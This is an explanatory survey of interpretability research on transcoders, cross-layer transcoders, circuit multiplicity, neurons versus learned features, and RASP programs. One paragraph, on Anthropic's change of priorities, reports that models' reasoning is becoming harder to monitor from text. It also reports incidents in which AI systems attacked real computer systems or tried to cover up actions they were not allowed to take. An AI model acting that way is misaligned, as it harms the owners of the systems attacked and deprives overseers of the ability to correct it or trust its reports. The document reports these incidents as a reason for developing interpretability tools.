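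The graphs still predict the effects of interventions fairly well. When the team switched off one feature and measured the effect on another, the effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. But matching the model's activations more closely evidently doesn't guarantee a more accurate account of its mechanism.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how training can produce a mismatch. Olah presents the note as preliminary, but the example is easy to check. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two neurons per number are enough for this, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder trained on random inputs finds these neurons. Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs the same list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned an additional feature that is active on p and writes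 p:

contribution to the output = p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

The original model processes p like any other input. The transcoder handles p differently because its sparsity penalty favours using fewer active features. Computing the three absolute values separately takes three active features, while recognising p as a whole takes one. Olah found that memorisation depended on how often p was repeated multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

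The two methods give the same output on p itself. Suppose λ = 1, b = 2, and the first number rises from 1 to 1.1. The original model's output changes to (1.1, 1, 1, 0, …), but the memorised feature writes (1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 0, …). Anyone who read the circuit from the transcoder would conclude that each output depends on all three inputs.

Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference. Training can penalise the transcoder when its Jacobian, the matrix of its responses to small changes in the input, differs from the MLP's. Comparing the full matrices would take a lot of compute, but comparing their effects on random directions gives the same result on average. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, although some of the remaining features were slightly off. Olah doesn't recommend a perfect match in real models. If a neuron helps to represent several features, the Jacobian will contain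 small responses unrelated to the feature being described, and a clean description should leave them out.

### How a CLT skips a step

Olah notes that ordinary transcoders can't depart very far from the model's own steps, because each has to reproduce the model's state after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every operation would probably be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom to depart from the model's steps, since a feature in the first layer can also contribute directly to the output of the tenth.

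*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post of February 2026 that became a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrates what this freedom allows. The team set the weights of a two-layer model by hand, so they knew its algorithm. The model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of the two is +1. The four neurons in the first layer compute

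e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the single neuron in the second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are +1 and b and d are −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If c and d are equal, then g and h are both 0, and so is i. The second layer depends on the results of the first, so this computation has two serial steps.

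The CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. It had learned a lookup table of eight first-layer features. Four of these are each active on one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and write both the XOR results and the final answer. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false. In this circuit, the inputs lead directly to the answer, and nothing uses the XOR results. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model did learn a second-layer feature that reads e, f, g and h.

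The sparsity penalty explains the difference. A faithful CLT would need active features in both layers, whereas the lookup table needs them only in the first. Giving an active feature another write vector adds little to the penalty. In Anthropic's version, the penalty depends on the length of all the feature's write vectors concatenated into one vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of ten layers, the concatenated vector has length √10, or about 3.2, while ten features that each write a vector of length 1 to a single layer have a total length of 10. The penalty also levels off for strongly active features, which reduces the added penalty further. CLTs that instead cap the number of active features don't penalize additional write vectors at all.

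Intervening between the two layers exposes the shortcut. In the example above, erasing e from the residual stream after the first layer changes i from 1 to 0, but according to the CLT's circuit, i should stay at 1.

### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

We don't know in advance what algorithm a real model uses, so the evidence there is indirect. The team's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for GPT-2 Small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, Kamal Maher and Kat Dearstyne measured how much each layer contributed to the top prediction on several dozen prompts. With a CLT, nearly all the contribution came from features in the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders it was spread roughly evenly across layers.

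One would expect this if CLTs skip steps. But one would also expect some of it if they work as intended, since a CLT is supposed to replace a series of repeated features with a single early one.

One case study examined how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence, which it has memorised. The model continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Per-layer transcoders show two groups of features behind this prediction. One promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Suppressing the verb-list features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls.

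The CLT had no counterpart to the verb features. In its graph, the features for "sell" connect mainly to features for individual tokens in the first two layers, as if the model had only memorised the phrase. The per-layer transcoders suggest instead that the model relies heavily on general grammar and that memorisation adds a correction. The steering results favour this second account because they show that the verb direction matters in the model itself. The team concedes, however, that the CLT could be right about this phrase and that the per-layer transcoders could be showing an intermediate step the model doesn't take.

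One LessWrong commenter argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to false predictions about new cases, and asked for inputs on which the toy CLT gives a wrong answer, such as numbers other than +1 and −1. The team replied that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still take different steps. The disagreement makes little practical difference to anyone who plans to intervene on a model, because erasing e already gives a result that the CLT's circuit fails to predict. Another reader thought the licence case might show only that this CLT had missed one feature. The team answered that the training objective rewards CLTs for missing features of this kind, and that more case studies were under way.

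The team's preferred remedy is to penalise each write vector separately, so that a feature writing to ten layers is penalised about as much as ten features. A commenter who had tried this on Qwen3 saw little change in how the active features were distributed over the layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next five layers or so. Training would also take much less compute, but a CLT could still skip steps within those five layers. The team had not systematically tested any remedy when it published the post.

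### A known circuit in GPT-2 Small

One partial check on a traced chain is to trace a behaviour that researchers have already explained by other means. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons that together promote two-digit years above the starting year and suppress those below it, with the boundary shifting as the starting year changes.

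The interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on the same model. The CLT matched the model's next token 59% of the time. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the graph for the 1711 sentence shows a dense path from the token "11" to the final position, as expected. The most influential features include several that are active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. One of these responds to prices and percentages as well as years, and another responded to a date in Roman numerals. Goodfire also unexpectedly found features for whether a number is odd or even.

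The graph did not recover the boundary that moves with the starting year in the same form. Goodfire varied the starting year from the original 1711 and measured which years each feature promoted directly. The top feature for the answer "18" promoted years above about 12 and suppressed those below, which is correct for 1711. But it did nearly the same for every other starting year, so it would promote "62" even when the starting year was 1790. Another feature depended on the starting year, but it was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted answers from about 10 to 30.

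Goodfire leaves the reason open. Features with narrow ranges might add up to a general comparison, in which case a graph for 1711 would show only the features for years near 11. Ameisen and colleagues had a similar problem with ordinary words. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Larger CLTs tended to have narrower features. Goodfire also measures one feature at a time and ignores its effects on later features. The test therefore shows that a CLT can find the right parts of a known circuit, but it doesn't establish that the CLT combines them as GPT-2 does.

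### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect match wouldn't show that a circuit contains the model's real steps if several different circuits matched perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One of their networks computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 sub-networks that still computed XOR without error.

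They then tried to label the neurons in each sub-network as logic gates. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", as "a without b, or b without a", or in many longer ways. Each sub-network's activations were consistent with 535.8 labellings on average, for a total of 45,543 across all sub-networks.

Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit also didn't settle which steps the network takes. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could stand for their intermediate values. For a perfect match, changing the neurons had to have the same effect as changing the value in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

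The problem grew with network size, with the median number of circuit explanations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it is unclear from the toy results which effect would be stronger in them. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

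*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines this question in pretrained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The prompts are two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the first step alone, which in this example is finding the country the tower is in. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, "France", above the final one. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

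Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that could change the preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had a modest preference for the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between modest and strong after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation.

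Two separate subsets of neurons may belong to the same mechanism. The model may spread one signal over many neurons, so that changing any few of them changes the output when two answers are nearly tied. Calling a particular four neurons "the circuit" would then be a mistake, but the description "France comes before Paris" could still be correct.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found another source of instability, the analyst's choices. The study used GPT-2 Small and the standard task of continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale varied seven settings of the circuit-finding software, such as the type of ablation and the measure of success, and took every option from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections found in either. Early layers dominated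 in 48% of the circuits and late layers in 44%.

Differences in size can explain some of the low overlap. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 that lay entirely inside one of 10,000 would share only 0.1% with it. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, pairs still differed 27% of the time in whether early, middle or late layers dominated, compared with 38% for random circuits. Mahale also considered whether the circuits might be different versions of one mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues had found in a related experiment, but the circuits' functional agreement was barely above chance. The study covers one small model and one task, and its circuits consist of whole heads and MLPs instead of features.

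### Interventions that narrow the choice

Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't narrow the options to a single explanation. In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, many sparse explanations remained, and they see no good reason to reject one because it needs one more neuron than another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two sources of ambiguity. If there is too little data to decide between explanations, restricting which explanations are allowed can help. If the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behavior alone, researchers need more targeted interventions.

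The direction of patching affects which routes it reveals. Suppose a model has two routes to "Austin", one through Texas and one directly from Dallas, and either is enough. Copying activations from a Chicago prompt into the Texas route leaves the answer unchanged because the direct route still works, so the Texas route appears irrelevant. Copying from the Dallas run into the Chicago run reveals both routes, since restoring either one brings back "Austin". If the model instead needs both routes, breaking either one destroys the answer, but restoring one alone does nothing. Running both tests therefore shows whether the model needs both routes or just one of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites this analysis by Heimersheim and Nanda as one reason different tests recover different circuits.

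The replacement value matters just as much. Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant that the model relied on rather than information about a particular city.

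The same check weakens the Eiffel Tower result a little. Activations from an unrelated two-step question also typically removed 85–92% of the preference for the final answer. Part of the original effect must therefore come from disrupting "Paris" rather than from supplying "France".

Cutting a single link, as in the XOR example, shows whether the model takes one step or two. Ablating a whole circuit is much less informative. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that such an ablation shows only its own effect on the prompts tested, not that the behaviour is located only in that circuit. Finding out which variables a model uses, and how they depend on each other, typically takes several different interventions.

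Some ambiguity may remain whatever researchers do. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different basic quantities but predict the same motions. If two descriptions of a model agree on every intervention anyone cares about, one can reasonably choose the more useful one. This reasoning doesn't justify the CLT's description in the XOR example, because it gives a wrong prediction when someone erases e.

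### Anthropic's change of priorities

The two best-known teams in the field have given up full reverse-engineering as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind announced a move to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team developed attribution graphs. According to Lindsey, the team's long-term aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the preceding year, it had given more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying what models do at other levels of abstraction.

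One reason Lindsey gives is that models are getting harder to monitor from the outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If less of the reasoning appears in the text, safety teams need tools that read the activations directly. Anthropic also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. It has also had to investigate incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These investigations often depend on knowing what the model was representing when it acted, or which part of the context led to the decision.

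## Should the steps be described in neurons or in learned features?

When researchers turn a traced chain into a program, the units they traced become its variables, so tracing different units gives a different program. In the hand-built XOR model, tracing neurons gives a two-step program that computes both XORs and then combines them, while tracing the features of a cross-layer transcoder gives a single-step lookup table.

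A full description of an MLP in neurons has no reconstruction error, because the MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' write vectors, each multiplied by the neuron's activation. It also doesn't require training a second network. Researchers turned to learned features because neurons seemed unreadable. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model, the rater could form no hypothesis about the median neuron. An OpenAI project of the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, cites both results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) and argues that researchers can study neurons directly after all.

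Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list three objections that led the field away from neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. A model can also represent a concept differently from one layer to the next, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Finally, facts seem to be spread over many neurons, so no single neuron stands for "Austin is the capital of Texas".

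### What a neuron writes, whatever activates it

The objection that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs concerns what activates it. The neuron's output varies much less, because it can only add a positive or negative multiple of its one write vector.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model's output toward "John". An automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't include the name.

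Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, used the J-lens to read what neurons write. They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The J-lens expresses only part of what the stream contains, so it could miss a second concept. The finding also doesn't rule out that a neuron writes one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. Much of the recent work therefore treats the two signs as separate units, or "poles".

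Shone and Dunlap tested whether meanings drift between layers by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. An output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Someone describing the transformer's computation as a program can therefore use the same name for a value when one layer writes it and when a much later layer reads it.

Facts are distributed across neurons, so making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A program for recalling the fact would need several readable lines that lead to the same answer, and deleting one would often not change the result.

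In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks in open models. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

### Tracing a circuit through neurons

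Arora and colleagues built attribution graphs from neurons and found two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured SAEs. Those comparisons represented neurons by the coordinates of the MLP's output, after its second matrix, where single coordinates have no special status. Using the activations before that matrix made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. The remaining gap between neurons and SAEs came from the attribution method, integrated gradients, which averages gradients at points between two inputs and can be noisy in deep models.

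Their replacement, RelP, needs only one backward pass. Suppose the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". If m is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, a neuron's attribution is

(activation on "The parents" − activation on "The parent") × ∂m/∂(activation)

As with transcoder graphs, the gradient holds attention weights and normalisation factors constant. It also freezes part of each gated neuron's nonlinear function, which leaves a product of two readings. If the readings are 4 and 3, their product is 12, but an ordinary gradient assigns 12 to each reading, or 24 in total. RelP halves both attributions so that they add up to 12, which keeps the total attribution the same from layer to layer.

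Arora and colleagues tested the method on four types of sentence in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average over the dataset, and measured how much of the difference between the two verb forms remained. In a second test, they removed only the chosen neurons. A circuit on the order of a hundred neurons was enough to control the verb. With about 200, nearly all of the difference remained in the first test and nearly all of it disappeared in the second. Circuits made of SAE features had to be about the same size.

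These few neurons only have to supply the choice between singular and plural, because the averages preserve whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. Including the connections makes the circuit much larger. Starting from 1,000 neurons, the team needed about 100,000 edges to preserve more than 80% of the difference.

For the capitals task, the team traced 50 questions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold. The team picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched those in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph. The Texas group has only two neurons, one in layer 6 and one in layer 21. When the team suppressed them, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

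Choosing neurons by their descriptions makes it easy to find the expected chain, so the steering tests are better evidence than the labels. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's supposed role, but steering the group for the word "state" did not. The most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group is active on "is" in phrases about state capitals. Steering it alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions, as if the model had stopped one step early. The six-group account does not cover the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit.

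### Sorting a neuron's activations into modes

A neuron's output alone doesn't show what caused the neuron to activate. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) take a neuron's strong activations and trace which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used the result. They call each trace a subcircuit and cluster the subcircuits into "modes". Two texts that look unrelated can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both.

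The Goodfire team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks the experts for each token. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare tornado mode, and the team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In a program, a neuron with two modes would need two names and a condition for choosing between them.

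AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is usually unrelated to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting the simulated values after ablating the neuron repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. The descriptions also helped a model write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

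All this applies only to strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. To justify ignoring the rest, Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on every forward pass, which raised the model's loss by just 2.9%.

The LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) makes this result look less impressive. It notes that the ablation left alone a shared expert that processes every token. If that expert's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together would lower the share to 12% for the same loss.

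The post's team then measured how many neurons 23 open models need if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
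| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are compatible with the 200 neurons for verb agreement, because preserving one distinction is a much smaller task than preserving every prediction. Together, the results suggest that a program for a single behaviour could be short even if one for the whole model would be unreadable.

The router may also account for some of the apparent clarity of expert neurons, which look unusually selective when measured only on the tokens it sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. The team hasn't yet tried this on the model Goodfire studied.

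### Transcoder features that match single neurons

If neurons are good units, a well-trained transcoder might learn features that match them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for such features in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A strongly active gated neuron behaves roughly like a detector for one direction, w_in + w_gate if its activation is positive and w_in − w_gate if it is negative. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its read vector closely matches one of these directions and its write vector closely matches the same neuron's write vector (a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 for both).

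Neuron features are a minority of features but are active far more often than the others. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, their share of features ranged from 5.9% in the 1B model to 37.1% in the 27B model, but they produced 58% to 83% of all feature activations. In attribution graphs, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one transcoder. They were much rarer in early layers.

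Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested whether the remaining features correspond to anything in the model. They compared the transcoder's response to small input changes with the MLP's own response, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The full transcoder and its neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while the remaining features alone scored about 0.05. A feature that appears to explain an MLP's output may therefore explain almost nothing about how the MLP computes it.

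Only about 22,000 of a transcoder's million features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B reappeared when it was retrained from a different random start. That is barely more than the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting each sign separately. But only just under half of these stable features were neuron features, compared with more than three quarters in a transcoder with 32,000 features. Some of the larger transcoder's other stable features may well represent something real.

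The starting point of training also has a large effect. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the read vectors at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share that ended up fairly close to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, with little loss in reconstruction quality. Training can evidently produce very different sets of features for the same MLP, which makes it harder to justify treating one set as the model's own variables.

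Two computations look similar whether we describe them in neurons or in learned features. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight clean features for the character position in a line followed a single neuron's response curve. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons important for addition. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found transcoder features matching these neurons, and ablating the features' contributions reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

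Transcoders did better on some finer distinctions. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 were active, and none of them meant just "red". The transcoder combined two to four neurons into features that did. When one of these features was active, its matching neuron's activations formed a cluster separate from those for the neuron's unrelated uses. A program written in transcoder features could therefore represent "red" with one variable instead of the combination of neurons it would otherwise need.

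Word pairs gave a similar result. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase, while the best neuron almost never was. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, neurons matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents these phrases as units or whether they are an artifact of the transcoder.

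Neurons also looked about as interpretable as transcoder features when the test used only their strongest activations, but less interpretable when it covered their full range. Keeping only the strongest neurons, without further training, gave a poor replacement for the original model. With a trained linear correction to the output, the replacement matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

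The study also bears on how cross-layer transcoders skip steps. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two of these transcoders and found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They call this result preliminary, but one would expect it if the features that write to later layers are the least faithful.

### The dispute over superposition

Cammarata's essay makes a broader claim than any of these experiments. If superposition causes polysemantic neurons, one neuron can represent unrelated concepts simply because they rarely occur together, and the combination gives no information about the neuron's function.

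Cammarata thinks the combinations are mostly meaningful and come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually starts responding to inputs related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call these inputs unrelated.

The main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model that gave some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that in a version with a more modern architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than several unrelated ones. Cammarata also reinterprets a 2019 circuit in which a car feature seemed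 to be hidden among dog neurons. No later neuron reads that combination, so the dog neurons weren't storing the car feature for later use.

For language models, the essay estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, with 2–4% not yet understood. Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on these numbers, since they depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. For example, a Titanic neuron also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Some of its other activations seemed unrelated because the analysis tool looked only at earlier text and missed the word "boat" that came just after.

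The essay attracted wide attention and some sharp criticism, which MIT Technology Review reported and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture significantly. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

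Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron mainly does is very different from knowing how hundreds of thousands of neurons produce an answer together. The 90% figure still needs an independent check, and the 23-model comparison team has announced a labelling study to provide one.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between and expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs more compression, and that superposition everywhere would create so much interference that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also notes that Goodfire's VPD, a method for decomposing a model's parameters, finds fewer active components in MLPs than there are neurons. This view would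 explain why neurons can be readable while the virtual weights between them still contain many accidental connections. Switching from learned features to neurons wouldn't remove that interference.

### Choosing the variables

The 2026 results are strong evidence that researchers can trace a circuit without first replacing its neurons with learned features. For later layers and strong activations, neurons are a sensible place to start. A transcoder feature that matches no neuron and disappears when the transcoder is retrained is a poor candidate for a program variable. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend avoiding transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as there are neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. The case for learned features is stronger in early layers and for concepts such as "red" that take several neurons to identify.

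Weak activations are harder to dismiss. A 2.9% rise in average loss could hide a complete failure on rare inputs, and interpretability is meant largely to catch unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) treats this purpose as central to judging the Goodfire results. The author also notes that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to commercial models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

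Neurons and learned features also both need to be grouped. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete neuron circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Transcoder graphs similarly need supernodes, which are groups of related features. The variables in a readable program are therefore likely to be groups, and two researchers who agree on the neurons could still write different programs by grouping them differently.

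Even a well-chosen group may not mean the same thing at every strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. These vectors were trained to behave this way, so a typical neuron's write vector may be more consistent. But if a program has a variable called "Texas", researchers should check that it still means Texas when the activation is three times as strong.

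## Can a chain of features be written out as a program?

With "city", "state" and "answer" as variables, the capitals chain takes two lines:

```
state  = state_of(city)
answer = capital_of(state)
```

An attribution graph for the Dallas prompt covers only that prompt. The two lines also predict what the model will do with Oakland or any other city, which a description must do to count as a program. But they leave out Claude 3.5 Haiku's direct route from Dallas to "Austin" and don't show how a transformer would carry out either step.

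Some researchers start with a program and work out which transformer could run it, while others start with a trained transformer and try to recover its program. Much of this work uses a small programming language called RASP or a variant of it.

### A language with a transformer's operations

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, in *Thinking Like Transformers*. A variable in RASP is a list with one value for each position in the text. The basic operations correspond to the parts of a layer:

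- An elementwise operation calculates a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP does.
- `select` compares a value at each position with a value at every position and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as being equal. This corresponds to a head's attention pattern.
- `aggregate` averages a value over the marked positions, which corresponds to what the head writes.

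A shorthand, `selector_width`, counts the marked positions. Four lines are enough to count how often each token occurs, and then how many positions have the same count:

```
same_token = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count      = selector_width(same_token)
same_count = select(count, count, ==)
result     = selector_width(same_count)
```

If the text is "a a b b c" and every position can read every other, the variables take these values:

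| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens | a | a | b | b | c |
| count | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| result | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

At the first "a", `same_token` marks positions 1 and 2, so the count is 2. Four positions have a count of 2, so each gets the result 4. Only "c" has a count of 1, so its result is 1.

Attention weights sum to one, so a head can average values but not add them. The model can still count matches if the text begins with a special marker and every position attends equally to the marker and to its matches. At an "a" with two matches, the marker gets 1/3 of the attention. If the marker carries the value 1 and everything else carries 0, the head writes 1/3. The MLP then converts this weight w into 1/w − 1, which is 2. For the second count, an "a" attends to four positions and the marker, so the marker gets 1/5 and the result is 4.

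The second count needs a second layer because a head can only compare counts that are already in the residual stream. When the first layer's heads run, the stream contains only tokens and positions. The counts appear after the first layer's MLP runs. Induction heads need two layers for the same reason. When Weiss and colleagues' software converts a program into a transformer's layout, it places every `aggregate` in a later layer than its inputs.

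This gives the depth that one program needs, but another program for the same task might need less. With only three letters, a single head could attend equally to every token and write the share of each letter and of the marker. A large enough MLP in the same layer could then look up the answer in a table. The table would grow quickly with the size of the alphabet and the length of the text.

Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the sizes their programs called for, and then smaller ones. Their double count differs slightly from the one above, since it counts distinct tokens instead of positions. The average test accuracies were:

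| Task | Size from the program | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a text | 99.9% | 23.1% | 41.2% |
| Double count | 99.0% | 40.5% | 83.5% |
| Ranking tokens by frequency | 93.9% | 84.0% | 90.2% |
| Checking one type of bracket | 99.3% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Sorting | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

The missing layer clearly matters for reversal and the double count. The sorting models didn't need it because they learned a different program. One head counted all the tokens at once, and each position then computed from the counts which token belonged there, which is possible when the alphabet is small.

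Even a model of the predicted size may not follow every step of the program. To reverse a text, the RASP program first calculates the text's length and then has each position read from the matching position at the opposite end. In the trained model, the second head performed the second step exactly. The first head should have attended evenly to the whole text to find the length, but it attended more to the last position, so the model apparently found the length in some other way.

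In most language models, each position can read only itself and earlier positions. If "a a b b c" runs through the same four lines with this restriction, the counts become 1 2 1 2 1 and the results 1 1 2 2 3. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) defines RASP-L, a variant of RASP for such models, as a subset of Python. It treats the last value of the output as the next-token prediction. This work led to the conjecture that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones.

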